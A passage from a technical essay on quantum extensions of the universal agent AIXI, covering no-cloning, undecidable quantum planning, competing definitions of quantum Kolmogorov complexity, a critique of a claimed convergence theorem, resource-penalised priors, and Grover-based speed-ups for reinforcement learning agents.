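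Perpendicular states are exempt, which is why a classical tester can copy actions and percepts.

The agent can't copy an unknown state that it receives from the environment. Given a single qubit that is equally likely to be in $|0\rangle$ or $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, the best measurement identifies the state with a probability of about 85 percent. Given twenty qubits all prepared in the same one of these states, the agent can measure Z on each. If the state is the superposition, the chance that all twenty results are 0 is about one in a million. Learning therefore depends on how many fresh copies the environment supplies. Perrier notes that the number of measurements needed to learn the complete state of $n$ qubits generally grows exponentially with $n$. Perrier also notes, however, that an agent needs only the features relevant to its choice of action, and that no-cloning may matter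 little if fresh copies are easy to obtain.

The theorem also prevents the agent from saving a copy of an unknown qubit to try a second action on the same instance. A classical machine's state could in principle be saved and reloaded, but AIXI can do this only if the environment offers an action for it.

The agent can plan without copying the qubit. In the three-cycle example, it compared Z and X by multiplying matrices, and it can copy those numbers as often as it likes. The sum over $k$ in the quantum Bellman equation is the same kind of calculation, though it may be very long, since the density operator of ten qubits has about a million entries. The agent can also make any number of copies of a quantum state it knows how to prepare. This includes the state of its own memory, unless an unknown state from the environment has entered that memory.

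### Reaching a goal with certainty

Barry and colleagues study planning in quantum observable Markov decision processes (QOMDPs), in which the agent knows the initial density operator and the Kraus matrices of every action, and updates the state after each result. In the classical counterpart, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world is always in one definite state that the agent can't see, so the agent updates a probability for each possible state. The agent knows the model in both cases, so it only has to plan, not learn.

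An algorithm can decide whether a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has a policy that reaches a given goal state with probability 1 in a finite number of steps. The same question is undecidable for quantum observable Markov decision processes (QOMDPs), the quantum counterpart of POMDPs. In both cases the goal state is absorbing, so the system stays there once it arrives.

The classical algorithm only has to track which states are possible, not how likely they are, because probabilities are never negative and so contributions to the same state can't cancel. With $n$ states there are at most $2^n-1$ sets of possible states, and the algorithm can check every policy on this finite collection.

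In a quantum system, contributions to the amplitude of a result can cancel. Applying one Hadamard gate to $|0\rangle$ makes both 0 and 1 possible measurement results, and applying a second makes 1 impossible again. To predict this, a planner needs the signs and sizes of the amplitudes after the first gate, as well as which results are possible.

The undecidability proof starts from a problem that Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin proved undecidable in 2012. A quantum system goes through the same measurement repeatedly, and the problem is to decide whether some finite sequence of results can never occur, whatever the initial state. If $K_i$ is the Kraus matrix for result $i$, such a sequence exists exactly when some product $K_{i_n}\cdots K_{i_1}$ is zero. Barry and colleagues turn each result $i$ into an action that either changes the state by $K_i$ or sends the system to the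 goal. The probability of missing the goal after the actions $i_1,\ldots,i_n$ is then the probability of observing the results $i_1,\ldots,i_n$ in the original system. The actions reach the goal with certainty exactly when that sequence of results is impossible, so an algorithm for the goal problem would also solve the undecidable one.

Ying and Ying (2014), in *Reachability Analysis of Quantum Markov Decision Processes*, independently proved a similar result for reaching a set of states instead of a single one.

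The contrast with classical planning depends on requiring the plan to reach the goal with certainty. *A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (2019) restates the result that, when the required probability may be below 1, it is undecidable even for classical systems whether some plan reaches the goal with at least that probability. Barry and colleagues also show that whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward is undecidable for both quantum and classical processes without a time limit, and equally hard to decide for both when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

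The difficulty also arises without quantum physics. *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020) calls the separation "apparent" because the goal problem is also undecidable for predictive state representations. These non-quantum models calculate the probabilities of future observations with matrices that may have negative entries, so cancellation can occur in them too.

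The planning problem for AIXI and QAIXI is usually easier. With a fixed lifetime and finitely many actions and results, a planner that knows the Kraus matrices can check every policy. With discounting and bounded rewards, it can ignore everything beyond the effective horizon and still compute an action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, as in a known classical environment.

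## What would replace the universal prior?

An agent that doesn't know which quantum environment it is in needs a prior over the candidates. AIXI's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ depend on program length, so a quantum version needs a way to measure the length of the shortest description of a quantum state or process. Several definitions of this length exist, and they can give very different values for the same state.

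### Four ways to describe one state

A state from one of Paul Vitányi's proofs brings out the differences. Let $x$ be a string of $n=1{,}000$ random bits, and let

$$|y\rangle=\frac{|0\ldots0\rangle+|x\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

Measuring all the qubits gives either 1,000 zeros or $x$, with equal probability. The figures below are for known $n$ and omit additive constants.

Vitányi, in *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Classical Descriptions*, uses programs made of ordinary bits and lets them miss the target, at a price. If program $p$ prepares the state $|z\rangle$, the complexity of $|y\rangle$ is

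$$\min_p\left[\ell(p)-\log_2|\langle z|y\rangle|^2\right].$$

The second term is the penalty, and $|\langle z|y\rangle|^2$ is the probability that $|z\rangle$ passes a test for $|y\rangle$. A very short program prepares $|0\ldots0\rangle$, which passes half the time, so the penalty is one bit. The complexity of $|y\rangle$ is therefore about 1, although any accurate description has to contain $x$. No $n$-qubit state has a complexity much above $2n$, because some $n$-bit string passes the test with probability at least $2^{-n}$. Specifying that string takes up to $n$ bits, and the penalty is at most another $n$.

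Berthiaume, van Dam and Laplante, in *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity*, count qubits instead. Their programs are quantum states, and a single program must produce the target state to any accuracy the user requests. The complexity of an $n$-qubit state is never much more than $n$, because the state can serve as its own program. For nearly every $x$, the state $|y\rangle$ does need about 1,000 qubits, because measuring the program's output yields $x$ half the time, and a much shorter string of qubits can't identify one of $2^{1000}$ possibilities that reliably.

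A qubit program may work only once, since running it can destroy it and nobody can copy it. A program that outputs a thousand copies of a classical string is only slightly longer than one that outputs a single copy, but for some single-qubit states, producing a thousand copies takes a program of about 10 qubits or more. Vitányi objects to qubit programs because their amplitudes could hide uncomputable information. Qubit programs also form a continuum, so a prior can't simply add up a weight for each one, as Solomonoff's does.

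In *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy*, Gács starts from a prior rather than from programs. A classical universal machine takes coin tosses as input and prints the description of a quantum state, which a device then prepares. Up to a constant factor, the resulting density operator is the universal semi-density matrix $\boldsymbol\mu$, where "semi" means its trace may be below one. Using a quantum computer instead would add nothing, since a classical one can simulate it given enough time.

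Gács defines two complexities from this matrix:

$$\underline H=-\log_2\langle y|\boldsymbol\mu|y\rangle,\qquad \overline H=-\langle y|\log_2\boldsymbol\mu|y\rangle.$$

The matrix gives $|0\ldots0\rangle$ a substantial probability and $|x\rangle$ a probability of about $2^{-1000}$. The first formula averages the probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm, which gives about 1. The second in effect averages the negative logarithms, which are about 0 and 1,000, and gives about 500. Gács prefers the second.

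Caterina Mora and Hans Briegel describe the circuit that prepares the state. *Second Quantized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) summarises their measure as the classical complexity of a circuit that reaches the state within an error $\varepsilon$. For $|y\rangle$, the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to one qubit and then controlled-not gates to the other positions where $x$ has a 1. The list of positions takes about 1,000 bits. For most states, the circuit's description gets longer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

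| Measure | What it counts | Value for $\lvert y\rangle$ | Highest value for $n$ qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitányi | Program bits plus penalty | 1 | about $2n$ |
| Berthiaume and colleagues | Program qubits | 1,000 | about $n$ |
| Gács, $\underline H$ | Bits | 1 | about $n$ |
| Gács, $\overline H$ | Bits | 500 | about $n$ |
| Mora and Briegel | Bits describing a circuit | 1,000 | exponential in $n$ |

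The last entry comes from *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, by Mora, Briegel and Kraus, which states the result for every definition that counts the classical bits needed to describe a state. Vitányi's limit of $2n$ does not contradict it, because exponentially many bits are needed only for descriptions accurate enough to reproduce the state. His measure accepts approximations whose probability of passing the test can be as low as one in a million for 20 qubits.

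### The universal machine and the error tolerance

A complexity measure that depends heavily on the machine is of little use for a prior. Vitányi avoids this by allowing only quantum machines built from one fixed rotation, with cosine 3/5 and sine 4/5. There are only countably many of these, and a universal machine simulates each exactly. Switching to another universal machine of this kind changes the complexity by at most a constant.

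The same claim is harder to prove for qubit programs. Berthiaume and colleagues rely on Bernstein and Vazirani's universal machine, which must be given the number of steps to simulate in advance, and their proof does not explain where this number comes from. In his thesis, *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and the Quantum Turing Machine* (2007), Markus Müller showed that a universal quantum machine can simulate any other until that machine halts, and then halt itself, without being given the running time. Programs that halt at different times are perpendicular states, so the running time is in effect classical information. Müller's result makes qubit complexity independent of the choice of universal machine, up to a constant.

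For QAIXI, Perrier defines the complexity of a quantum environment $Q$ as

$$K_Q(Q)=\min\bigl\{\ell(p):\ \bigl\|\,U|p\rangle|0\rangle-|Q\rangle|\text{aux}\rangle\,\bigr\|\le\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

Here $|Q\rangle$ is a state representing the environment's channel, and $|\text{aux}\rangle$ is the state of leftover work qubits. The programs in this formula are strings of ordinary bits, although Perrier later describes them as strings of qubits. He assumes that changing the universal machine lengthens programs by at most a constant. This assumption is easy to satisfy with ordinary bits and Vitányi's restricted machines.

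The fixed error $\varepsilon$ is a more serious problem. Berthiaume and colleagues considered a measure of this type and wrote that it "does not appear to be robust". A state may be easy to describe within one error but very hard to describe within a smaller one, or easy to describe on one machine but not on another.

Allowing a fixed error $\varepsilon$ in descriptions also makes a prior's total weight infinite. If a 10-bit program outputs an environment, infinitely many other computable environments lie within $\varepsilon$ of that environment, such as those that rotate a qubit by slightly different angles. The program counts as a description of all of them, so each has a weight of at least $2^{-10}$.

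The fix is to count only programs that produce $Q$ itself, to any requested accuracy, and to require that no program be a prefix of another. The weights then sum to at most one. From here on, $K_Q$ uses this corrected definition.

### An operator in place of a probability

QAIXI's universal mixture is a weighted sum of states:

$$\Xi_Q(a_{1:m})=\sum_Q2^{-K_Q(Q)}\rho_E^Q(a_{1:m}).$$

The density operator $\rho_E^Q(a_{1:m})$ is the state that environment $Q$ has prepared just before the observation in cycle $m$. If $M_e$ is the operator for the percepts $e_{1:m}$, their probability is

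$$\xi_Q(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\mathrm{Tr}[M_e\,\Xi_Q(a_{1:m})].$$

For this to cover all $m$ percepts, the environment's register must also hold a record of the earlier ones.

Two hypotheses about a single qubit show how it works. Let the state $|0\rangle$ have weight 1/4 and the state $|+\rangle=(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ have weight 1/8. Then

$$\Xi=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac1{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac1{16}\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

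Once the mixture is divided by its trace, 6/16, a direct measurement (Z) gives 0 with probability 5/6, and a measurement after a Hadamard gate (X) gives 0 with probability 2/3. If the second hypothesis were a fair coin instead of $|+\rangle$, the off-diagonal entries would vanish. The Z probability would still be 5/6, but the X probability would drop to 1/2.

Now suppose that all the environments' states are diagonal in one basis and that the agent measures only in that basis, so that all observables commute. Each $\rho_E^Q$ is then a list of ordinary probabilities $\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ along the diagonal. The entry of $\Xi_Q$ for a series of percepts becomes

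$$\sum_\nu2^{-K_Q(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

This is AIXI's mixture $\xi$ up to a constant factor, provided that $K_Q$ and $K$ agree up to a constant on classical objects. Vitányi and Gács proved this agreement for strings under their definitions. Berthiaume and colleagues proved only that qubit programs are never much longer than classical ones. Müller later proved the converse, which they had left open.

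The two priors stay within a constant factor of each other as long as the percepts are classical, even when the observables do not commute. Simulating a quantum environment adds only a constant number of bits to a classical program, so $\xi_Q$ is at most a constant times $\xi$. QAIXI's class also contains the classical environments, so $\xi$ is at most a constant times $\xi_Q$. For predicting percepts, $\xi_Q$ is therefore another universal prior of the kind AIXI already uses. A constant factor can still change how an agent acts, as it did with the dogmatic prior, but this comes from the choice of machine and not from quantum physics.

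### The initial error is at most K ln 2

Solomonoff induction owes its convergence to dominance, which also holds for operators. Write $A\ge B$ if $A-B$ has no negative eigenvalue, which means that $A$ gives every measurement result at least as much weight as $B$ does. Let $\rho^\star$ be the state of the true environment and $K$ its complexity. As in the classical case, dropping all the other terms of the mixture leaves

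$$\Xi_Q\ \ge\ 2^{-K}\rho^\star.$$

Gács proved the corresponding theorem for $\boldsymbol\mu$, which dominates every semi-density matrix that a program can approximate from below. *Algorithmic No-Cloning Theorem* (2018) restates the theorem with an explicit factor, the universal probability of a program that does the approximating. Gács's theorem is for finite-dimensional systems, which QAIXI also assumes. For infinite-dimensional systems, *On Gács' quantum algorithmic entropy* (2014) derives a universal matrix from an unproved conjecture, while *Quantum entropy and complexity* (2017) reports an existence theorem that uses a different notion of approximation.

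The quantum relative entropy measures how far the mixture is from the true state:

$$D(\rho^\star\,\|\,\Xi_Q)=\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[\rho^\star(\ln\rho^\star-\ln\Xi_Q)\bigr].$$

The logarithm preserves the order between operators. This needs a proof, because other increasing functions, such as the exponential, do not preserve it. Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives $\ln\Xi_Q\ge\ln\rho^\star-K\ln2$, and therefore

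$$D(\rho^\star\,\|\,\Xi_Q)\ \le\ K\ln2\cdot\mathrm{Tr}\,\rho^\star=K\ln2.$$

For a pure state, the relative entropy to $\boldsymbol\mu$ is exactly $\overline H\ln2$, which gives Gács's second complexity a direct meaning for induction. For the state $|y\rangle$ above, the relative entropy is about $500\ln2\approx347$, while the bound for a 1,000-bit program is 693. The bound can also be enormous because, as Perrier notes, an $n$-qubit state may take a number of bits exponential in $n$ to describe.

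Perrier's version of the bound is $K\ln2+\ln(1+g)$, where $g$ is the total weight of the other environments divided by the weight of the true one. The $K\ln2$ term is unnecessary, because the true environment's share after normalisation is $1/(1+g)$, which makes $\ln(1+g)$ a bound by itself. This bound is never larger than $K\ln2$.

### Why the 1/t bound does not follow

Perrier then states a convergence theorem: in cycle $t$, the expected relative entropy between the true state and the agent's updated mixture is at most

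$$\frac{K\ln2+\ln(1+g)}{t}.$$

He presents this as Theorem 1 but begins the proof sketch by calling the proof an open question. He argues that the relative entropy never rises on average, so the improvement in each cycle is at least zero. The improvements add up to at most the initial value $D_0$. He concludes that the error in cycle $t$ is at most $D_0/t$.

This last step is invalid, because the improvements may all come late. Suppose each cycle supplies a fresh qubit and the agent considers only two environments. In the true one, which has complexity 2, the qubit is always $|0\rangle$. In the other, which has complexity 1, it is $|0\rangle$ for 999 cycles and $|1\rangle$ from then on. The weights are 1/4 and 1/2, so the true environment's share is 1/3. No measurement in the first 999 cycles can change this share, because the two environments supply identical qubits. Just before the observation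 in cycle 1,000, the agent's mixture is

$$\tfrac13|0\rangle\langle0|+\tfrac23|1\rangle\langle1|,$$

and its relative entropy from the true state is $\ln3\approx1.10$. The theorem promises at most $(2\ln2+\ln3)/1000\approx0.0025$.

The example meets all three of the theorem's conditions:

- Condition C1, "ergodicity", asks for some $\delta>0$ that limits the average change in the true state. Here the state never changes. In fact the condition excludes nothing, because the distance it uses is never above 2 and one can always choose $\delta=2$.
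- Condition C2 asks for measurements that are informative about the state. The agent can use a measurement whose statistics determine any qubit state completely.
- Condition C3 asks for finite $K$ and $g$. Here $K=2$ and $g=2$.

The theorem still fails if the class is enlarged to all computable environments. If the qubit is always $|0\rangle$, the full mixture assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(t)}$ to a change in cycle $t$, as in the sunrise example. When $t$ is a large power of two, this is far more than any constant divided by $t$. Perrier writes that his theorem reduces to Solomonoff's bound when all observables commute, but Solomonoff's bound limits the sum of the errors over all steps.

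A $1/t$ bound does hold for the average error. The percept probabilities are ordinary numbers, so the classical argument applies to them unchanged, and their expected errors add up to at most $K\ln2$. The average error over the first $t$ cycles is therefore at most $K\ln2/t$. Perrier also derives a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for how well any measurement could distinguish the agent's belief from the true state, but that rate depends on the same invalid step.

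An agent can predict its percepts correctly and still have wrong beliefs about the state. If it always measures Z, it cannot tell $|+\rangle$ qubits from qubits set to $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ by a fair coin, so equal starting weights on the two hypotheses never change. If the source supplies $|+\rangle$, the relative entropy between the true state and the agent's mixture stays at $\ln(4/3)\approx0.29$ in every cycle, and the total error grows without limit.

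To prove that the agent's belief converges to the true state at a definite rate, one would need at least the following:

- An update that follows each environment's own dynamics. Perrier's update applies one map to the whole mixture, although the candidates may change their states in different ways between measurements. Storing a label for $Q$ next to each state would fix this.
- A lower limit on what the agent learns. For example, if every cycle reduced an error of $D$ by at least $cD^2$, the error after $t$ cycles would be at most $1/(ct)$. Condition C2 gives no such guarantee, because it covers the present state and not later changes in the source.
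- A convergence theory for sequences of operators that depend on random measurement results. Perrier names this as a major technical hurdle, and adds that the effect of imperfectly informative measurements is also unknown.

Even with all of this, the rate would be slower than $1/t$ in some cycles unless the class excluded environments that change without warning.

### Charging for time, energy and memory

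None of these priors accounts for how long a program runs. Perrier suggests a complexity measure that also counts resources, such as a circuit's depth or the number of time steps in a simulation. Leonid Levin proposed a simple classical measure of this kind in the 1970s, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

If the prior penalizes computation time, the difference between classical and quantum machines is no longer a constant. Suppose an environment contains 1,000 qubits and a quantum computer can simulate it in a million steps. Levin's penalty is then about 20 bits. A classical program that stores all the amplitudes needs about $2^{1000}$ steps, so its penalty is about 1,000 bits. Unless there is a faster classical method, the environment's weight is lower by a factor of $2^{980}$ on the classical machine, and the bound on total prediction error is higher by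 about 680. A prior that penalizes time could therefore give a reason to replace the classical reference machine.

*QKSA* (Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels, 2023) describes an agent, the Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent, that takes resource use into account. It aims to learn about a quantum process, so it values the change in its estimate of the process rather than an outside reward. Its hypotheses come from a fixed list of methods for quantum process tomography, which reconstruct an unknown process from measurements. The agent itself is a classical program.

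The weight of each method $p$ is $2^{-c(p)}$, where the cost $c(p)$ replaces the program length. The agent first discards methods that exceed a limit on any of five quantities: program length, energy, approximation, memory and running time. It then combines the five into $c(p)$. Once an agent has learned its environment or failed to, it copies itself with a random change to the cost formula. Agents whose predictions keep failing die out, so the population can adapt the formula to its environment.

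Sarkar and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on fixed limits alone, as AIXI$tl$ does. Good values for the limits are hard to choose. A sharp limit excludes a model just beyond it, however well that model predicts, and leaves the weights of the models within it unchanged. And one resource can often replace another, as when extra memory saves time. Their own agent still has upper limits, but these can evolve too.

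Using a fixed list of methods gives up universality, because dominance covers only the environments that those methods can model. The formula for trading resources against each other also changes between generations in response to results, so no single prior supports an error bound for the whole population. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that no such formula is uniquely correct and that each does badly in some environments. They have written a working prototype, but the paper reports no tests of how well it learns.

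In the second part of *Ultimate Intelligence* (2016), Özkural measures an induction system by the volume and energy of its computation as well as by program length, and introduces a version of algorithmic entropy with a limit on energy. These quantities account for physical resources that $K$ ignores, and they connect the theory to what a real machine could do.

There are two objections to any prior of this kind. The first is that it assumes the world can be simulated quickly on the reference machine. With Levin's logarithmic penalty, a mistake about this does little harm, as the 680 in the example shows. With a penalty proportional to the running time itself, a world that takes $2^{1000}$ steps to simulate would have almost no weight, and the agent might never learn it.

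The other objection is that the result depends more on the choice of universal machine. Two machines that differ only in program length agree up to a constant. But if one needs the square of the other's running time, Levin's penalty, which is the logarithm of running time, doubles, and the gap grows with the length of the computation. Energy and volume depend less on a machine's instruction set, but someone still has to decide how many bits of program length should count as equal to a joule.

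## Does a quantum agent learn or compute faster?

A quantum agent could save computing time, memory, or interactions with its environment. The evidence is strongest for computing time, because some quantum calculations have no known fast classical method. An agent can also learn from far fewer interactions, but mainly when it receives or sends quantum states that are not measured in transit. AIXI's definition sets no limit on time or memory, so saving either matters only to agents with such limits.

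### What a classical simulation costs

A program that stores every amplitude of $n$ qubits needs memory for $2^n$ numbers, but a program can use much less memory if it runs for longer. The amplitude of a result is a sum over all routes to it through the circuit, like the two routes to $|1\rangle$ that cancel after two Hadamard gates. Each Hadamard gate can double the number of routes, so a circuit with 100 of them has up to $2^{100}$ routes, or about $10^{30}$. Adding up the routes one at a time needs little memory but may take $10^{30}$ steps.

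Weakly entangled systems are much cheaper. For a chain of qubits with little entanglement between its parts, a program can store two small matrices per qubit, one for 0 and one for 1. To get the amplitude of a string, it multiplies the matrices for that string's bits and takes the trace. For example, the matrices

$$A_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

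give 1 for a string of only 0s or only 1s and 0 for any other string. Divided by $\sqrt2$, these are the amplitudes of $(|0\ldots0\rangle+|1\ldots1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. For 100 qubits the program stores 800 numbers instead of $2^{100}$.

The width of the matrices, called the bond dimension, grows with the entanglement. Perrier states that if the bond dimension stays constant and measurements are local, a classical agent can come within $\varepsilon$ of QAIXI's value in polynomial time. He supports this with known methods for estimating many properties of a state from few random measurements, but gives no full proof. The claim is plausible for prediction but too strong for planning. Suppose an environment without entanglement rewards the agent only if its actions solve a large logic puzzle it has already seen. Checking a solution is easy, but finding one may take a classical computer exponential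 time, whereas QAIXI has no time limit.

### The boson-sampling environment

Perrier's example of an environment that is hard to simulate uses boson sampling, which Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed in 2011. Identical photons enter a fixed network of beam splitters, and detectors register where they come out. The agent acts by choosing where the photons enter, and the detector readings are its percept.

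The amplitude of an output pattern is the permanent of a matrix that describes the network. A permanent is a determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. If two photons enter a balanced beam splitter from different sides, the amplitude for leaving on different sides is

$$\mathrm{perm}\,\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=-\frac12+\frac12=0,$$

so they always leave together. The best exact methods for $k$ photons take roughly $2^k$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 photons.

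Perrier supposes that a quantum device can produce each percept in polynomial time, but that computing the percept probabilities to within $2^{-n}$ is #P-hard. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are each quick to check. He concludes that no "classical AIXI with total running time" can get close to the optimal value unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes, each apparently harder than the last, and a collapse would mean that all the classes from some level up are equal. Most complexity theorists do not expect this.

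The quoted phrase lacks a time limit, but the rest of the argument concerns agents that run in polynomial time, so it does not apply to AIXI. A permanent is a finite sum, so a short program can compute the percept probabilities, and $K$ does not depend on how many steps this takes. AIXI can therefore learn this environment like any other computable one.

The argument also needs a suitable reward, because if every action earns the same reward, an agent that predicts nothing is optimal. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer cannot compute the probabilities to within $2^{-n}$ either. But it can produce samples, which are enough to estimate an average. With 10,000 simulated percepts, the typical error in estimating the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.005.

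A classical agent can collect the same 10,000 samples by acting in the real environment. A quantum agent that already knows the network can simulate these interactions instead. A quantum computer can thus reduce the number of real interactions even when the agent exchanges only classical information with the environment, but only compared with a classical agent that lacks the time to run the simulation itself.

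### Quantum search over programs

Catt and Hutter ask whether a quantum computer could speed up universal prediction. The exact universal prior remains uncomputable, because quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can. Catt and Hutter therefore use Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to print the data.

Their main tool is an extension of Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996 for finding a marked item in an unsorted list. All items start with the same amplitude. Each round reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four items, the amplitudes start at ½. After the sign reversal they are ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼. The reflection turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a measurement finds the marked item with certainty.

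If a fraction $Q$ of a longer list is marked, the probability of finding a marked item after $k$ rounds is

$$\sin^2\bigl[(2k+1)\arcsin\sqrt Q\bigr].$$

For small $Q$, the probability of success comes close to 1 after about $0.79/\sqrt Q$ rounds, and further rounds lower it. A classical search needs about $1/Q$ tries. Quantum counting finds the number of marked items by measuring how fast the amplitudes change from round to round.

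Catt and Hutter simplify the speed prior to make it computable. For a string of $n$ bits, they consider only programs of $n$ bits and limit their running time. The classical method runs all $2^n$ programs under a series of time limits and counts those that print the string, which takes time of order $n^4\,2^n$. Quantum counting reduces this to $n^4\,2^{n/2}$. For 40 bits, this cuts the time by a factor of about a million, but the time still grows exponentially with $n$.

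Another of their algorithms uses repeated measurements to estimate the share of programs that print the string. It takes time of order $n^4/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, which is exponentially faster than the classical method if $\varepsilon$ is fixed. For a random string, however, the share may be only about $2^{-n}$, and an estimate with a larger error is useless. With $\varepsilon=2^{-n}$, the algorithm takes time of order $n^4\,2^{2n}$, which is longer than the classical method takes. The problem is worse for prediction, which divides one such small share by another.

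To avoid tiny numbers, Catt and Hutter suggest giving each program the past data $y$ as input and counting the programs that print $y$ followed by the new symbols. They conjecture that this "quasi-conditional" prior is close enough to the real one. There is good reason to doubt this, because "copy the input, then write 1" and "copy the input, then write 0" are equally short programs, whatever the input is. After a million 1s, the quasi-conditional prior would still give a 0 substantial probability, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would give it almost none.

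Catt and Hutter also use this prior in an agent called AIXIq. Its running time includes a factor exponential in the product of the numbers of actions, observations and remaining cycles. With two actions, two observations and ten cycles left, this factor is $2^{80}$. They prove that computing their simplified speed prior is a #P problem and suspect that it is #P-hard, which they take as evidence against any exponential quantum speed-up. Their results support only the quadratic speed-up for computing the prior itself.

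### The memory cost of contextuality

A classical program that simulates contextual measurements one at a time must store some information about the earlier ones. In the Peres–Mermin square, the results must multiply to −1 in the last column and to +1 in every row and in the other two columns. If an agent measures the entries of one row or column in sequence, in any order and with repetitions, quantum mechanics requires the results to have the specified product and to stay the same whenever the agent repeats a measurement.

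The program can be treated as a machine with a few internal states. Each state holds a table of nine prepared results, and some measurements switch the machine to another state. The machine needs more than one state because no single table gives the correct value for every product.

Two states aren't enough either. Suppose the product of the entries $a$, $b$ and $c$ is wrong in state 1. To hide the error, at least one of these measurements, say $a$, must switch the machine to state 2. Repeating $a$ must give the same result, so state 2 has the same value for $a$. It also has the same value for $b$, because the agent could measure $b$, then $a$ if the machine is still in state 1, and then $b$ again, and the two results for $b$ must agree. The same argument applies to $c$, so the product is also wrong in state 2.

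Three states are enough, as this machine shows. The signs follow the order of the entries in the square.

| State | X on first, X on second, XX | Z on second, Z on first, ZZ | XZ, ZX, YY | Measurements that switch the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + | + + + | + + + | ZZ to state 2, YY to state 3 |
| 2 | − − + | + + + | + − − | X on first to state 3, Z on second to state 1 |
| 3 | − − + | − + − | + + + | X on second to state 2, ZX to state 1 |

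In state 1, for instance, the last column has the wrong product. If the agent measures ZZ and gets +1, the machine moves to state 2, where XX gives +1 and YY gives −1, so the product is −1 as required.

Three states correspond to $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. Matthias Kleinmann and colleagues proved in 2011 that this is the minimum for the square. They also showed that reproducing sequences of measurements on two qubits takes more than two bits in general, although two qubits can carry at most two bits of retrievable information.

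The need for extra memory doesn't affect AIXI, because its history already contains every earlier measurement and result. It matters for an agent that must predict from a fixed-size memory, though the extra memory in this example is very small.

### Quantum search over action sequences

If every exchange passes through a classical interface, a classical agent with enough computing time can match any quantum agent cycle for cycle. To save interactions, Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel (2016), in *Quantum-enhanced machine learning*, let the agent submit many action sequences in superposition and apply Grover's algorithm to them. Their basic method requires an environment with the following properties:

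- It is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same percepts and reward.
- It resets after a fixed number of cycles, which make up one episode.
- It gives at most one reward per episode.
- It keeps no trace of the actions after the episode.

Grover's algorithm needs a sign reversal for each winning sequence, but an environment normally reports a win by changing a reward from 0 to 1. The agent therefore prepares the reward register in the state $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Swapping 0 and 1 turns this into $(|1\rangle-|0\rangle)/\sqrt2$, which is the same state with the opposite sign. The sign attaches to the winning sequence, and the reward register is unchanged. If the percepts depend on the actions, erasing them without leaving a record takes another episode.

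An agent that chooses between two actions in each of ten cycles has 1,024 possible action sequences. If only one of them wins, a classical agent that tries them one by one needs about 512 episodes on average. Grover's algorithm needs 25 rounds, or 50 episodes if each round takes two. With twenty cycles, the classical agent needs about 524,000 episodes on average, and Grover's algorithm needs about 1,600.

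A measurement then gives the agent a winning sequence of actions but not the percepts that go with it, so the agent plays the sequence once in the ordinary way to obtain them. It also trains an internal copy of a classical learner by simulating many episodes until the copy happens to win in the same way. From then on, this copy chooses the actions. Dunjko and colleagues prove that the quantum agent outperforms the original learner if early success improves later performance. This happens, for example, in a maze whose percepts indicate the right direction, because one successful run helps the learner connect percepts with directions.

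Hamann and Wölk (2021), in *Performance analysis of a hybrid agent for quantum-accessible reinforcement learning*, study an agent that returns to quantum search after each update of its policy. If a classical agent takes $T_c$ episodes and $J$ rewards to learn a task, on average, the hybrid agent takes at most

$$T_q\le\alpha\sqrt{T_c\,J}$$

episodes. The constant $\alpha$ is 4.5 if each round takes two episodes and the agent doesn't know its chance of winning. A task that takes the classical agent a million episodes and 100 rewards would take the hybrid agent at most 45,000. If noise limits the search to $k$ rounds in a row, the gain shrinks to a constant factor. For $k=5$ and two episodes per round, the hybrid agent learns about ten times faster.

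Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Hamann and colleagues let episodes get longer during the search. If every sequence that won before still wins, the best strategy is to continue Grover's algorithm as if nothing had changed. The environment can also be random, but only if the agent can treat its randomness as part of a reversible quantum process.

### An exponential gap

The gap becomes exponential in environments with a suitable hidden structure. Dunjko, Liu and colleagues built one such environment in *Exponential improvements for quantum-accessible reinforcement learning* (2017), from a problem that Daniel Simon devised in 1994. The environment contains a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits and a function $f$ that gives two different inputs the same output exactly when they differ by $s$, so that $f(x)=f(x\oplus s)$. The agent enters an input one bit per cycle, sees the output at the end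 of the episode, and gets a reward only if the input was $s$.

A classical agent can find $s$ by looking for two inputs with the same output, which takes about $2^{n/2}$ episodes. A quantum agent submits all inputs in superposition and measures the output, which leaves the input in the state

$$\frac{|x\rangle+|x\oplus s\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

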